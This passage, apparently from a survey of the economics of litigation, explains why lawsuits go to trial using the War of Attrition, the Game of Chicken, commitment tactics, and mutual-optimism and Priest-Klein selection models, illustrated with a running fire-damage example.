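In one equilibrium, each side quits at a rate of 5% a month for the first six months. After that, with ten months or less to go, both would rather wait for the trial than concede, so neither quits. The case has about a 55% chance of reaching trial, even though the two sides agree about everything and each loses, on average, by going to trial.

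That equilibrium depends on the two sides being evenly matched. Suppose the plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning, which makes the plaintiff's chance worth twelve months of legal bills and the defendant's worth eight. Once four months have passed, the plaintiff will not quit, but the defendant would still rather concede than wait for the trial, so the defendant will concede by then. Since the plaintiff can foresee this and will wait, the defendant does best to concede on the first day. Hendricks and colleagues find that most applications with a fixed end have no mixed equilibrium unless the players are symmetric.

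A War of Attrition over the whole claim therefore needs an open-ended process, or costs that are large compared with the expected judgment. Negotiations before anyone files can be open-ended, so a defendant can stall. Costs are often large relative to the judgment in small claims that need expensive evidence, but less often in big cases. Lin, Liu and Whalley cite a 2015 survey that put the median cost of taking a patent case through trial at $5 million when more than $25 million was at stake. An even chance of winning $25 million is worth $12.5 million, so a firm that can raise the money would still prefer a trial to surrender.

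### Why the two sides don't split the difference

Litigants can also settle instead of going to trial or surrendering. In the open-ended contest, each side expects to gain nothing from fighting, so any division of the $100,000 would leave both better off. Maynard Smith remarks that "rational beings" would toss a coin and let the loser retreat at once. Litigants can do better than a coin toss by settling for $50,000.

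The game leaves this out because, as Myatt puts it, a War of Attrition is bargaining with fixed proposals, where agreement requires one side to give in. The proposals need not be all or nothing. Suppose the plaintiff in the fire case insists on $60,000 and the defendant on $40,000, and the trial is three months away, with each side paying $5,000 a month until then. The prize is now the $20,000 between the two demands, so each side quits at a rate of 25% a month. This lasts only one month, because by then each side has just $10,000 left to pay and the settlement range has shrunk to between $40,000 and $60,000. After that, both sides would rather go to trial than accept the other's figure. The chance that neither gives in during the first month is about 61%.

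This version fits the running example much better because each side starts out preferring the other's demand to a trial. It still doesn't explain why neither side will move to $50,000, but one possible explanation is reputation. Gieczewski discusses models in which a few people never surrender, which gives everyone else a reason to imitate them. In those models, a side that offers to compromise may reveal that it isn't one of those few, which gives its opponent more reason to hold out.

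Ordover and Rubinstein (1986), in *A Sequential Concession Game with Asymmetric Information*, also rule out compromise. The players have a limited number of chances to concede before a final date, when the result is revealed. One of them already knows what it will be. In equilibrium, this informed player concedes at the beginning with a large probability. If that doesn't happen, each player concedes with a probability that keeps the other indifferent between conceding and waiting another period. Sobel (1989), in *An Analysis of Discovery Rules*, treats this as a model of settlement, with a trial as the final date.

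### Contests with many battles and changing fortunes

The basic game also omits much of what happens in a lawsuit. The sides can only stay or quit, and nothing they learn along the way changes their prospects.

Agastya and McAfee (2006), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, model a contest as a tug of war. The contest starts at a point on a line, with one player's winning position at each end. In each round, both players choose how much effort to spend, and neither gets that effort back. Whoever spends more moves the contest one step toward their own end, and the first to reach their end takes the prize.

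This helps explain why the weaker side doesn't surrender immediately. Suppose a party is four lost battles away from losing $100,000, and values money 10% less for each round it waits. Even if it stopped trying, its loss would be equivalent to losing about $66,000 today, so it has something to gain by keeping the contest going. As one side nears defeat, both spend more, and the losing side becomes less likely to win the next battle. If the players begin far from both ends, they may reach a stalemate in which neither makes any effort.

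Agastya and McAfee wrote mainly about wars and battles for markets. They mention one lawsuit, between the farmer Percy Schmeiser and the agricultural company Monsanto, as an example of a very unequal contest. The motions and discovery disputes in a lawsuit resemble a series of battles, but a single ruling, such as a dismissal, can end the case. A stalemate is also harder to maintain when a court sets the schedule.

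In Gieczewski's model, the cost of fighting shifts unpredictably over time. Both sides can see these shifts, and what is bad for one is good for the other. The model has only one equilibrium, in which each side quits once conditions turn sufficiently against it. Between the two quitting points, in what Gieczewski calls the disputed region, both keep fighting, each hoping conditions will turn in its favor. A larger prize or lower costs make a side more likely to win, unlike in the basic game.

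The examples in *Evolving Wars of Attrition* are price wars, protests and military conflicts, not lawsuits. Litigants also face surprises, such as a witness who performs badly or a ruling that makes the next stage more expensive. If these surprises keep a lawsuit going, exchanging private information won't end it, because neither side knows what will happen next.

Gieczewski also considers letting a side give up part of the prize and fight on over the rest. This never helps when the prize is money that both sides value equally, because it reduces both sides' reasons to fight by the same amount. The result assumes that a side gets nothing in return for its concession, but a defendant who settles gets the plaintiff to give up the claim. The comparison of a lawsuit with a protest or a war is weakest on this point.

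### Patent suits in which either firm can quit

Other models treat a lawsuit as a series of options, which are rights to do something later without an obligation to do it. A litigant who pays for discovery, for example, buys the chance to go on to trial but can still stop if the evidence is disappointing.

Several of these models are explicitly about litigation. *The Unexpected Value of Litigation* (Grundfest and Huang, 2006) compares a lawsuit to a two-stage research project. The parties learn something after the first stage and have no private information. *The Valuation of a Dynamic Litigation Process* (Grenadier and Grenadier) treats filing a suit as buying an option on a further option, and studies the effects of court delays and of rules that shift costs to the start of a case. Such models are mainly relevant to whether a plaintiff would carry out a threat to sue.

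Lin and colleagues add a defendant who may also quit because of the cost. A firm with a patent earns monopoly profits until a challenger enters the market with a similar product. If the patent holder sues, both firms keep paying legal costs until the court rules, which happens at a random time. The patent holder regains its monopoly if it wins; otherwise, both firms stay in the market. Before the ruling, the patent holder can withdraw the suit, or the challenger can leave the market. They can also settle, in which case the challenger stays and pays a share of its future profits as a royalty.

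Demand for the product rises and falls, and each firm stops paying for the suit if demand drops below its own threshold. The firm with the lower threshold wins the battle of attrition because the other gives up first. In an earlier version, *A Real Options Model of Patent Litigation* (2024), a patent holder with more staying power may continue the suit to exhaust the challenger's resources. When demand is low, the patent holder can sometimes force the challenger out just by threatening to sue.

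Settlement can fail in this model even when the firms share the same information and beliefs. If one firm is much more willing to pay for litigation, it expects the other to quit and will not accept a royalty that the other would agree to. Firms that are similarly willing to keep paying settle more easily. More volatile demand makes settlement less likely because it raises the value of waiting to see how demand changes.

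Lin and colleagues find that the firms settle only when the challenger's gain from entering the market is large enough relative to the patent holder's loss. Suppose the patent holder earns $100 million a year alone, and each firm earns $40 million once the challenger enters. The patent holder then loses $60 million a year, which even a royalty of all the challenger's profit would not cover. If the products were less similar, the patent holder might still earn $80 million alongside a challenger earning $40 million, and a royalty of half the challenger's profit would cover the loss.

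This explanation for failed settlements depends on the kind of deal the firms can make. In the first example, they would together earn $20 million a year more if the challenger left, so the patent holder could profitably pay it to go, but the model allows only royalties. Competition law often restricts payments to a rival for staying out of a market, so this assumption may be reasonable for patent disputes. In the fire case, however, a trial only moves money from one side to the other, and a single payment can settle the whole dispute.

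## The Game of Chicken: each side holds out to make the other yield

In the Game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, they crash. Each driver most wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. Biologists call the same game Hawk-Dove.

In Chicken, each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whereas in the War of Attrition each side can wait to see whether the other gives in. Suppose the two sides in the fire case have one last chance to settle before each must spend $15,000 on a trial. A hard plaintiff insists on $60,000, and a hard defendant refuses to pay more than $40,000. A soft bargainer gives in to a hard one, two soft bargainers settle for $50,000, and two hard bargainers go to trial. The table shows how much of the $100,000 each side ends up with on average, with the plaintiff's amount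 first.

| | Defendant is soft | Defendant is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Plaintiff is soft** | $50,000, $50,000 | $40,000, $60,000 |
| **Plaintiff is hard** | $60,000, $40,000 | $35,000, $35,000 |

### How Chicken differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma

Neither choice is dominant, because each side wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Being hard gains a party $10,000 against a soft opponent but costs it $5,000 against a hard one.

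The two games differ only in the order of the two worst outcomes.

| Outcome for a party | Game of Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It is hard and the other is soft | Best | Best |
| Both are soft | Second | Second |
| It is soft and the other is hard | Third | Worst |
| Both are hard | Worst | Third |

The worst outcome in Chicken is for both sides to hold out, so a party that is sure the other will hold out should give in, whereas a party in the Prisoner's Dilemma fears being exploited and protects itself by taking a hard line.

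McAdams argues that such a small difference in payoffs should make the two games about equally common. Yet a 2008 search found only 101 law review documents that mention Chicken or Hawk-Dove, compared with more than 3,000 that mention the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Which game a dispute resembles depends on how bad the fight is compared with giving in. If a trial cost each side only $8,000, each would end up with $42,000 by going to trial, more than the $40,000 it gets by yielding. Being hard would then be the dominant strategy, and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. McAdams makes the same point about property. Two neighbors who disagree about a boundary are playing Chicken if each values the strip of land less than avoiding a shouting match or a fight, but if the land is valuable enough, each would rather fight than give it up.

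A party may also want a trial for its own sake. *Why Civil Cases Go to Trial* (Gross and Syverud, 1997) pairs strategic bargaining with the desire for vindication. A defendant who valued a day in court at $10,000 would count a trial as worth $45,000 and hold out whatever the plaintiff did.

### Who yields

The game has two equilibria in which the parties avoid trial. In one, the plaintiff is hard and the defendant is soft, and they settle for $60,000. In the other, the roles are reversed and they settle for $40,000. The even split is not an equilibrium, because either side could gain $10,000 by turning hard.

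The payoffs don't determine which side gives in. If each expects the other to yield, both hold out and the case goes to trial. A trial in this game is therefore a failure to coordinate, because both sides know that one of them should yield but disagree about which one.

The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which neither side can predict what the other will do. Let *q* be the chance that the other side is hard.

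- Being soft brings $50,000 − $10,000*q* on average.
- Being hard brings $60,000 − $25,000*q* on average.

The two are equal when *q* is 2/3, so each side is hard two-thirds of the time. Both sides are hard in 4/9 of cases (2/3 × 2/3), and these go to trial. One side yields to the other in another 4/9, and both are soft in the remaining 1/9. Each side receives an average of $43,333, which is $6,667 less than if both were always soft.

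Anything that creates a shared expectation about who will yield can prevent the trial. Suppose a mediator tosses a coin in front of both sides and tells the loser to give in. A plaintiff who loses the toss and expects the defendant to hold firm gets $40,000 by complying and $35,000 by defying the mediator, so the plaintiff complies even though the mediator cannot compel anyone. Each side averages $50,000 and no case is tried. McAdams and the psychologist Janice Nadler tested a similar idea in the laboratory and found that a recommendation changed how people played Hawk-Dove, even when a mechanical device had picked it at random.

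Courts may once have worked this way. Medieval Iceland had courts but no sheriff to enforce their judgments, so a winner had to gather relatives to do it. On McAdams's account, the judgment still mattered because it led everyone to expect the winner to fight, which made it harder for the loser to find supporters.

Shared expectations can also be unfair. McAdams describes an experiment by Hakan Holm with a related game, in which two players gain only if they settle on the same outcome but each prefers a different one. In the study's first round, held in Sweden, players pressed for their preferred outcome 68% of the time against a woman and 48% against a man, and men earned 27% more than women.

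### How a party can tie its own hands

A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins at Chicken, because the other driver now has to swerve. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, analyzed tactics of this kind, in which a negotiator gains by giving up the freedom to compromise. He compared them to the "last clear chance" doctrine in accident law, which concerns which party could still have prevented the accident after the other no longer could. Similarly, when one negotiator can no longer compromise, only the opponent can still prevent deadlock.

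One tactic is to delegate the negotiation to someone with limited authority. Suppose the electrician's insurer sends a claims adjuster to the final meeting with authority to pay no more than $40,000, and nobody can change the limit before trial. If the plaintiff knows this, the plaintiff will accept $40,000 rather than go to trial for an average of $35,000. But the limit has to fall inside the settlement range. If it were $30,000, the plaintiff would go to trial because the average award is higher.

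A side can also stake its reputation on standing firm. A company might announce that it never pays more than a certain amount for a certain kind of claim, so that any larger payment would embarrass it. Schelling points out that this works only if outsiders can see both the initial position and the final result. A plaintiff could weaken the company's pledge by offering to keep the settlement confidential. Firm positions also tend to rest on a principle, because it is hard to look immovable about an arbitrary figure.

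A reputation is worth more to a party with many cases. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private citizen, because it must protect its reputation in later accident claims. Suppose that if the insurer in the fire case gave in, ten other claimants would each get $1,000 more from it. Yielding would then leave the defendant's side with $30,000 instead of $40,000, less than the $35,000 from a trial. The insurer would hold out whatever the plaintiff did, and a plaintiff who understood this would settle for $40,000. The plaintiff can't make an equally convincing threat because they have no later cases.

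A party can also arrange a penalty for giving in. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000. But this kind of commitment is weak if the opponent can also bargain with the third person. Here, the third person earns nothing unless the buyer pays more than $16,000, so the seller could threaten to sell at $16,000 unless the third person accepts a small payment to cancel the bet.

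### When both sides commit

Schelling describes a culture in which a person who says "cross my heart" can never go back on an offer. The first person to make such an offer wins, as long as the other hears it in time. If the two bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and then they are bound to incompatible positions and make no deal.

The same could happen in the fire case if the insurer fixed its limit at $40,000 on the same day the plaintiff made a binding promise to accept no less than $60,000. Committing is itself a game of Chicken, because each side gains by committing if the other doesn't, but both end up at trial if both commit. These tactics can therefore move the contest to an earlier stage without removing the risk of trial.

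A party that can't be reached has an advantage, because news of the opponent's commitment can't deter it from making its own. A party may also help its opponent find an excuse to back down. Schelling suggests bringing in new subjects, so that outsiders can't easily compare the result with the original demands. The electrician might pay $40,000 and also rewire the shop, which would let the defendant keep to the limit and the plaintiff claim to have received more. But if the plaintiff can see this way out from the start, the limit is a weak threat.

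### From a metaphor to a model

People who write about litigation mostly use Chicken to describe stubborn bargaining, and only occasionally as a formal model. McAdams's count of 101 documents covers every area of law, so fewer than that must be about settlement. Economists who model settlement rarely use the two-by-two game. In most of their models, one side makes an offer, the other responds, and private information explains why some cases go to trial.

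One of the few direct applications to litigation concerns who will sue. American courts enforced covenants that barred homeowners from selling to non-white buyers until the Supreme Court ended this in 1948. Any of several neighbors could sue to enforce the same covenant, which McAdams notes put them in a game of Hawk-Dove. Each wanted another to pay for the lawsuit, but all considered it worst if nobody sued.

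*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Cooter, Mnookin and Marks, 1982) is the closest formal treatment of hard bargaining over a settlement. In its model, each side chooses its demand from a range of amounts. It knows how opponents behave in general, but not how hard this one will bargain. A higher demand brings in more money if the case settles, but makes a trial more likely. In equilibrium, each side makes its best demand given its expectations, and those expectations match how opponents actually behave. Some cases still go to trial because hard bargainers sometimes meet each other.

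A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose the plaintiff in the fire case thinks the most the defendant will agree to pay is equally likely to be any amount between $35,000 and $65,000. The plaintiff makes one demand, and the case goes to trial if the defendant refuses it.

| Plaintiff's demand | Chance of settling | Plaintiff's average result |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 83% | $39,167 |
| $45,000 | 67% | $41,667 |
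| $50,000 | 50% | $42,500 |
| $55,000 | 33% | $41,667 |
| $60,000 | 17% | $39,167 |

The plaintiff does best by demanding $50,000, although this leads to a trial half the time. A lower demand would settle more cases but give up too much in each. The plaintiff risks a trial to seek a better deal, so a trial can occur even when neither side is wrong about the strength of the case.

This approach also means that no one has to choose at random. In the simple game of Chicken, the 2/3 can be the share of opponents who bargain hard, perhaps because of their temperament or attitude to risk.

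### Why a costlier trial can help the side that pays for it

In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, trials become less likely as they become more expensive, as one would expect. When the two sides are symmetric, the chance that each is hard equals what it gains by being hard against a soft opponent, divided by half the settlement surplus. In the fire case this is $10,000 divided by $15,000, or 2/3, so the chance that both are hard and go to trial is 4/9. If a trial cost each side $30,000 instead, each would be hard only a third of the time, and the chance of a trial would fall to 1/9.

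The result is stranger when only one side's trial costs rise, because the other side becomes softer in the mixed equilibrium. Suppose a trial would cost the defendant $20,000 and the plaintiff still $15,000. The defendant is still hard two-thirds of the time, because that keeps the plaintiff indifferent, and the plaintiff's payoffs haven't changed. The plaintiff, however, is now hard only half the time.

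The defendant therefore gets its way in a third of cases and the plaintiff in a sixth. Before the change, each did so in two-ninths. The defendant's average result rises from $43,333 to $45,000, even though a trial now costs it more. The War of Attrition has the same defect, since its mixed equilibrium favors the side with higher costs.

In the simplified example above, a single party's choice responds more plausibly to a higher trial cost. If a trial cost the plaintiff $25,000 instead of $15,000, and defendants behaved as before, the plaintiff's best demand would fall from $50,000 to $45,000, and two-thirds of cases would settle.

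The mixed equilibrium also predicts too many trials. For only 1% of cases to be tried, each side would have to bargain hard 10% of the time, which means a hard bargainer could gain only $1,500 from a soft one. Real trial rates are even lower, although their denominators include many cases that judges dismissed before the parties had to choose.

### One choice or many

The most serious objection to Chicken is that litigants don't make a single simultaneous choice. They exchange offers for months and can change their minds until the trial begins, or even later. If the defendant learns that the plaintiff will insist on $60,000, the defendant does better to pay than to go to trial. In this model, a trial therefore happens only if both sides make their final choices without seeing each other's, or committed themselves earlier.

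Extra meetings before the last one don't prevent a trial in this game, but they affect when cases settle. Suppose the two sides can meet every week at no cost, and play the mixed equilibrium at the final meeting. Reaching that meeting is worth $43,333 to each side, more than the $40,000 a side gets by yielding to a hard opponent. Both sides therefore hold out at every earlier meeting, and the case settles on the last day or not at all. This fits the common pattern of settlements just before trial, but the result depends on waiting being cheap.

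A choice between hard and soft also leaves out most of the offers that litigants could make. McAdams acknowledges that any two-by-two game omits much of real bargaining, including the exchange of offers and private information. He thinks the best of these simple games for bargaining is the one Holm used, known as the Battle of the Sexes, rather than Chicken. In the fire case, each side would name either $40,000 or $60,000, and they would settle only if they named the same figure. This captures the need to agree on one of several possible deals. Chicken better handles the case where the plaintiff asks for $40,000 and the defendant offers $60,000, because under Holm's rules they would go to trial, when in reality they would settle at once.

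More flexible models can make an even split stable. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, both sides choose how tough to be at the same time. A tougher side gets a larger share, but toughness also makes a breakdown more likely. In equilibrium they split the gains evenly, because a side with a larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough. Suppose each side in the fire case picks a number for its toughness. The chance of a trial is the sum of the two numbers, and each side's share of the $30,000 surplus is its number divided by that sum. In equilibrium each side picks 1/4, so half of the cases go to trial and the rest settle for $50,000.

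Friedman and Wittman (2003), in *Litigation with Symmetric Bargaining and Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, also have the two sides move at the same time, with the plaintiff naming a demand and the defendant an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, they settle halfway between the two. Otherwise they go to trial. Each side has a private indication of what the court will award. A trial is possible even when the defendant's information points to a higher award than the plaintiff's does. The two sides can miss a deal without either being too optimistic, because each tries to get a better price.

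Bargaining can also fail before either side has taken a hard position. In *Costly Pretrial Agreements*, Anderlini, Felli and Immordino (2019) assume that both sides have all the relevant information but must spend money before they can negotiate. If one side bears much of that cost and has little bargaining power, the two sides may never reach an agreement, even though a trial wastes money overall. In the fire case, a plaintiff who expects to give in and accept $40,000 gains only $5,000 compared with a trial. If preparing for settlement talks costs the plaintiff $6,000, the plaintiff will not negotiate, and the two sides will spend $30,000 on a trial.

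## The coin toss: a trial as a gamble on a close case

In the three games so far, the two sides can agree about the odds and still end up in an expensive fight. In the coin-toss model, they fight because they disagree about the odds, and they have the most room to disagree when a case is close.

People who compare a trial to a coin toss may mean that courts decide partly at random, that the parties can't predict the decision, or that the cases reaching trial are close. Any of these can be true without the others. A judge who always follows a rule the parties don't know is hard to predict but doesn't decide at random. If a judge did toss a coin, both sides would know the exact odds. And even if courts always decide clear cases consistently, most trials may still involve close cases because the clear ones settle.

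### Who makes the comparison

Almost nobody recommends deciding cases by coin toss. Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, ranks it among the most serious forms of judicial misconduct. The economist Gordon Tullock came closer than most to defending arbitrary decisions. In a 1980 book, he argued that an unclear contract has no correct interpretation, and he thought it perverse that courts spend so much time looking for one.

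Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *The Judging Game*, use the coin toss to describe the cases that reach a judge. In their model, the arguments in an easy case clearly favor one side, so both sides foresee the result and settle. In a hard case the arguments are evenly balanced. Studying them doesn't help an unbiased judge decide, so the ruling might as well be a coin toss, but a judge with even a slight bias will follow it.

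If only hard cases came to court, studying the arguments would be a waste of effort for the judge. But if the judge stopped studying them, people with weak claims would go to court and hope to get lucky, and the judge would make avoidable mistakes. In equilibrium, the judge studies the arguments only some of the time, and a few easy cases reach court. With the stakes and costs of the fire case, the judge would study the arguments 40% of the time.

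That is hard to believe of real judges, although Sandroni told Kellogg Insight (*Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice?*, 2025) that it could also mean giving every case less than full attention. The claim is that a healthy court system sends judges the cases that offer little basis for a decision other than a coin flip, but Sandroni also said that "we're not saying that judges should rule by flipping a coin".

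### A gamble that neither side should want

If the judge in the fire case actually tossed a coin, the plaintiff would still have an even chance of winning, so the settlement range would still be $35,000 to $65,000. If the parties agree on the odds, randomness alone gives them no reason to go to trial.

Landes (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of the Courts*, calls such a trial an unfair gamble, because on average each party does worse than it would by settling. He wrote mainly about criminal cases, in which a prosecutor and a defendant bargain over the sentence, and extended the model to civil suits in an appendix.

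People who dislike risk have a further reason to settle. Shavell (1981), in *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial*, defines a risk-averse party as one that cares about uncertainty itself as well as the average result. In one of Shavell's examples, a plaintiff's satisfaction is the square root of their wealth, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Suppose the plaintiff in the fire case has $37,500 in savings. A trial would leave the plaintiff with either $122,500 or $22,500. The square roots are 350 and 150, which average 250, the square root of $62,500. That is the plaintiff's savings plus $25,000, so the plaintiff would be as happy with a $25,000 settlement as with a trial. Someone who cared only about the average result would need $10,000 more to settle.

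A defendant with the same attitude and $137,500 in savings would pay as much as $75,000, so the range would widen to $25,000 to $75,000. If an insurer that doesn't mind the risk is paying instead, the range is $25,000 to $65,000, and its midpoint falls from $50,000 to $45,000. Risk aversion makes a settlement more likely, but a plaintiff who is the only risk-averse party will probably get less.

A party that likes risk may prefer a trial even when both sides agree on the odds. For that to happen in the fire case, the gamble itself would have to be worth more to the two sides combined than the $30,000 they could save by settling. *Mutual Optimism and Risk Preferences in Litigation* bases its model of trials on attitudes to risk. It draws on Prospect Theory, a psychological account of choice in which people often gamble to avoid a loss.

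### How much disagreement it takes

Most economists have explained trials by the two sides' differing estimates of the odds. Landes, Richard Posner and the economist John Gould developed the basic rule in the early 1970s. Let *p*<sub>P</sub> and *p*<sub>D</sub> be the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win.

- The least the plaintiff will accept is *p*<sub>P</sub>*J* − *c*<sub>P</sub>.
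- The most the defendant will pay is *p*<sub>D</sub>*J* + *c*<sub>D</sub>.

The case goes to trial if the plaintiff's minimum is higher than the defendant's maximum, which happens when

*p*<sub>P</sub> − *p*<sub>D</sub> > (*c*<sub>P</sub> + *c*<sub>D</sub>)/*J*.

The right-hand side is the joint cost of a trial divided by the stakes. In the fire case it is $30,000 divided by $100,000, or 0.30, so the plaintiff's estimate must be more than 30 percentage points above the defendant's.

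| Plaintiff's estimate | Defendant's estimate | Least the plaintiff will accept | Most the defendant will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $35,000 | $65,000 | Settlement |
| 60% | 40% | $45,000 | $55,000 | Settlement |
| 70% | 30% | $55,000 | $45,000 | Trial |
| 30% | 70% | $15,000 | $85,000 | Settlement |

The last row shows that disagreement about the likely outcome leads to trial only if each side rates its own chances higher than the other side does. Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, calls this "mutual optimism". If both sides are pessimistic, they have more room to settle than if they agreed about the likely outcome.

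In Katz and Sandroni's model, the parties disagree about the judge. A plaintiff in a hard case who believes the judge leans their way feels sure of winning, while a defendant who knows nothing about the judge puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50%. In the fire case, that 50-point gap would be enough to cause a trial.

The parties can also disagree about the size of the judgment. If both think the plaintiff has an even chance of winning, but the plaintiff expects a judgment of $180,000 and the defendant expects $100,000, their estimates of the average result differ by $40,000. That is more than the $30,000 they would save by settling, so they go to trial.

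Settling also costs money. If negotiating and drafting an agreement cost each side $2,000, settlement would save only $26,000, and a gap of 26 points would be enough to send the case to trial.

Higher stakes make trials more likely under this rule, provided that costs don't rise as fast. A claim for $1 million with the same $30,000 in costs would go to trial if the two sides' estimates differed by slightly more than three points. Posner uses this to answer an argument, made in an earlier study, that adding interest to judgments wouldn't affect settlement because interest raises the value of the case to both sides in the same proportion. Settlement depends on the gap in dollars, which interest widens. Suppose the plaintiff in the fire case puts the odds at 60% and the defendant at 32%. They can settle for anything between $45,000 and $47,000. If the court would add 10% interest, the plaintiff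 would want at least $51,000 and the defendant would pay no more than $50,200.

Delay makes trials less likely, since a judgment is worth less today if it comes years later. Landes found some support for this in 86 federal court districts. Among civil cases filed in 1957, a 10% longer expected wait was associated with a trial rate about 4% lower.

Cheaper trials also make settlement less likely, because the parties save less by settling. Posner warns that a reform that cuts the cost of a trial may therefore raise the total cost of resolving disputes. If a trial cost each side in the fire case $5,000 instead of $15,000, a gap of just over ten points would be enough to lead to a trial. Total spending on trials would fall only if the number of trials less than tripled.

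Gould noticed that even two pessimists might prefer a trial if they could bet on it. Suppose the plaintiff in the fire case thinks he has a 30% chance of winning, while the defendant thinks the plaintiff's chance is 70%. They agree that whoever wins the case will pay the loser $100,000. After legal costs, the plaintiff now expects to gain $55,000 and the defendant expects to lose only $45,000. No settlement could leave both as well off. Posner doubts that this matters in practice, because courts wouldn't enforce the bet and each side would have a reason to lose the case on purpose.

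Litigants can also sign more modest contracts, such as an agreement on the minimum and maximum the defendant will pay, whatever the court decides. *Contracting on Litigation* (Spier and Prescott, 2018) shows that contracts tied to the verdict let risk-averse litigants limit their risk, speculate on the outcome, or both. Fewer cases settle as a result, because a trial becomes more attractive to people who disagree about the odds.

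### A line of cases and a legal standard

The rule takes the two estimates as given. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, modeled how the parties form those estimates and used the model to predict which disputes are most likely to go to trial.

They place every dispute on a line according to its facts. In the fire case, the line could measure how careless the electrician was. Suppose the legal standard is 50 points, so the court holds an electrician liable only at 50 or above.

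Neither side knows the exact score. Each side's reading of the facts equals the true score plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero. If the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is ten points, about two-thirds of readings fall within ten points of the true score.

Each side knows that its reading may be wrong, so it calculates the chance that the true score is at or above the standard. A side with a reading of 50 puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50%. If the reading is 40, the plaintiff will win only if that reading is at least ten points too low, which has a 16% chance. If the reading is 30, the plaintiff's chance is about 2%.

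*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) compares two disputes in which the parties' readings differ by one standard deviation. In the first, the plaintiff's reading is at the standard and the defendant's is one standard deviation below it, so they estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and 16%, a gap of 34 points. In the second, the plaintiff's reading is two standard deviations below the standard and the defendant's is three, so their estimates are about 2% and 0.1%, a gap of about two points. Only the first dispute would go to trial in the fire case.

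| Plaintiff's reading | Defendant's reading | Plaintiff's estimate | Defendant's estimate | Gap in points | Trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 2% | 0.1% | 2 | No |
| 40 | 30 | 16% | 2% | 14 | No |
| 50 | 40 | 50% | 16% | 34 | Yes |
| 55 | 45 | 69% | 31% | 38 | Yes |
| 60 | 50 | 84% | 50% | 34 | Yes |
| 70 | 60 | 98% | 84% | 14 | No |
| 80 | 70 | 99.9% | 98% | 2 | No |

In every row, the parties disagree by the same ten points about how careless the defendant was. That difference can change who wins if the defendant's care was close to the legal standard, but if it was far above or below, both sides expect the same winner regardless of whose estimate is correct.

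In this model, the true score determines the court's decision. If the electrician's true score is 52, the plaintiff will win every time the court hears the case. The odds of 50% or 16% reflect only what a party knows. In most other models of litigation, the outcome itself is random, so the same case could go either way.

Klerman and Lee suggest a technical reason for starting with facts instead of probabilities. If a case had a true probability of 95% and the parties' errors were equally likely to be high or low, some parties would estimate a chance above 100%. Priest and Klein avoid this problem by placing the facts of a case on a line with no ends.

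### Why plaintiffs win about half the time

Priest and Klein's best-known prediction is that plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% as both sides' estimates become more accurate.

Suppose electricians' scores run from 20 to 80, and disputes become steadily more common as the score rises. Electricians are then liable in three-quarters of the disputes, so plaintiffs would win 75% of the time if every dispute went to trial. The table shows roughly what happens when the parties can settle, assuming the stakes and costs of the fire case and that each side judges the odds from its own reading alone.

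| Standard deviation of readings | Share of disputes tried | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 12% | 65% |
| 4 points | 5% | 56% |
| 2 points | 2% | 53% |

As the readings become more precise, the parties can agree about more disputes, and those that still go to trial lie closer to the standard. There are twice as many disputes at 60 as at 40, but only about 7% more at 51 than at 49. A narrow enough band around the standard therefore contains almost as many losing cases as winning ones, however the full set of disputes is distributed.

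The court decides each of these cases correctly, and plaintiffs win half of the trials because the cases fall evenly on both sides of the standard. The limit can't be reached, since parties whose estimates were perfectly accurate would never go to trial.

### When one side has more to lose

The 50% prediction depends on both sides having the same amount at stake. Suppose a loss would cost the electrician $200,000, because other customers would bring similar claims, while the plaintiff would still win only $100,000. The defendant will now pay up to $200,000 times its estimated chance of losing, plus $15,000, to settle.

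If two readings are 20 points apart and the stakes are equal, the case goes to trial when the midpoint between the readings is from about 35 to 65, a range centered on the standard. If the defendant has twice as much at stake, the range narrows to about 35 to 55. The defendant now settles many of the disputes it would probably lose, so the electrician isn't liable in most of the cases that still go to trial, and plaintiffs win less than half of them.

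By the same reasoning, the plaintiff's win rate rises above 50% if the plaintiff has more at stake. A plaintiff might, for example, want a ruling to use against other defendants.

### Which of the predictions hold

Priest and Klein supported their predictions with graphs and simulations but didn't prove them. More than thirty years later, in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (2016), Lee and Klerman distinguished six claims in the article and worked out when five of them are true. In a 2014 paper, they had already examined the sixth, that one can infer nothing about the law from win rates.

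| Hypothesis | Claim | Is it true in the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Tried cases are not a random sample of disputes | Yes |
| Fifty-percent limit | The win rate approaches 50% as estimates become accurate | Yes, if the stakes are equal |
| Fifty-percent bias | The win rate at trial is closer to 50% than if every dispute were tried | Sometimes |
| Asymmetric stakes | As estimates become accurate, the side with more at stake wins more than half | Yes |
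| Irrelevance of the dispute distribution | As estimates become accurate, the mix of disputes stops affecting the win rate | Yes |
| No inferences | Win rates at trial reveal nothing about the law | Generally not |

The fifty-percent bias can fail when the parties' estimates are imprecise. Suppose half of all electricians in disputes are liable, but most of those fell just short of the standard of care, while most of the others were very careful. Plaintiffs would win 50% of the time if every dispute were tried. But plaintiffs win most of the disputes near the standard, so settling the clearer ones raises their win rate at trial above 50%.

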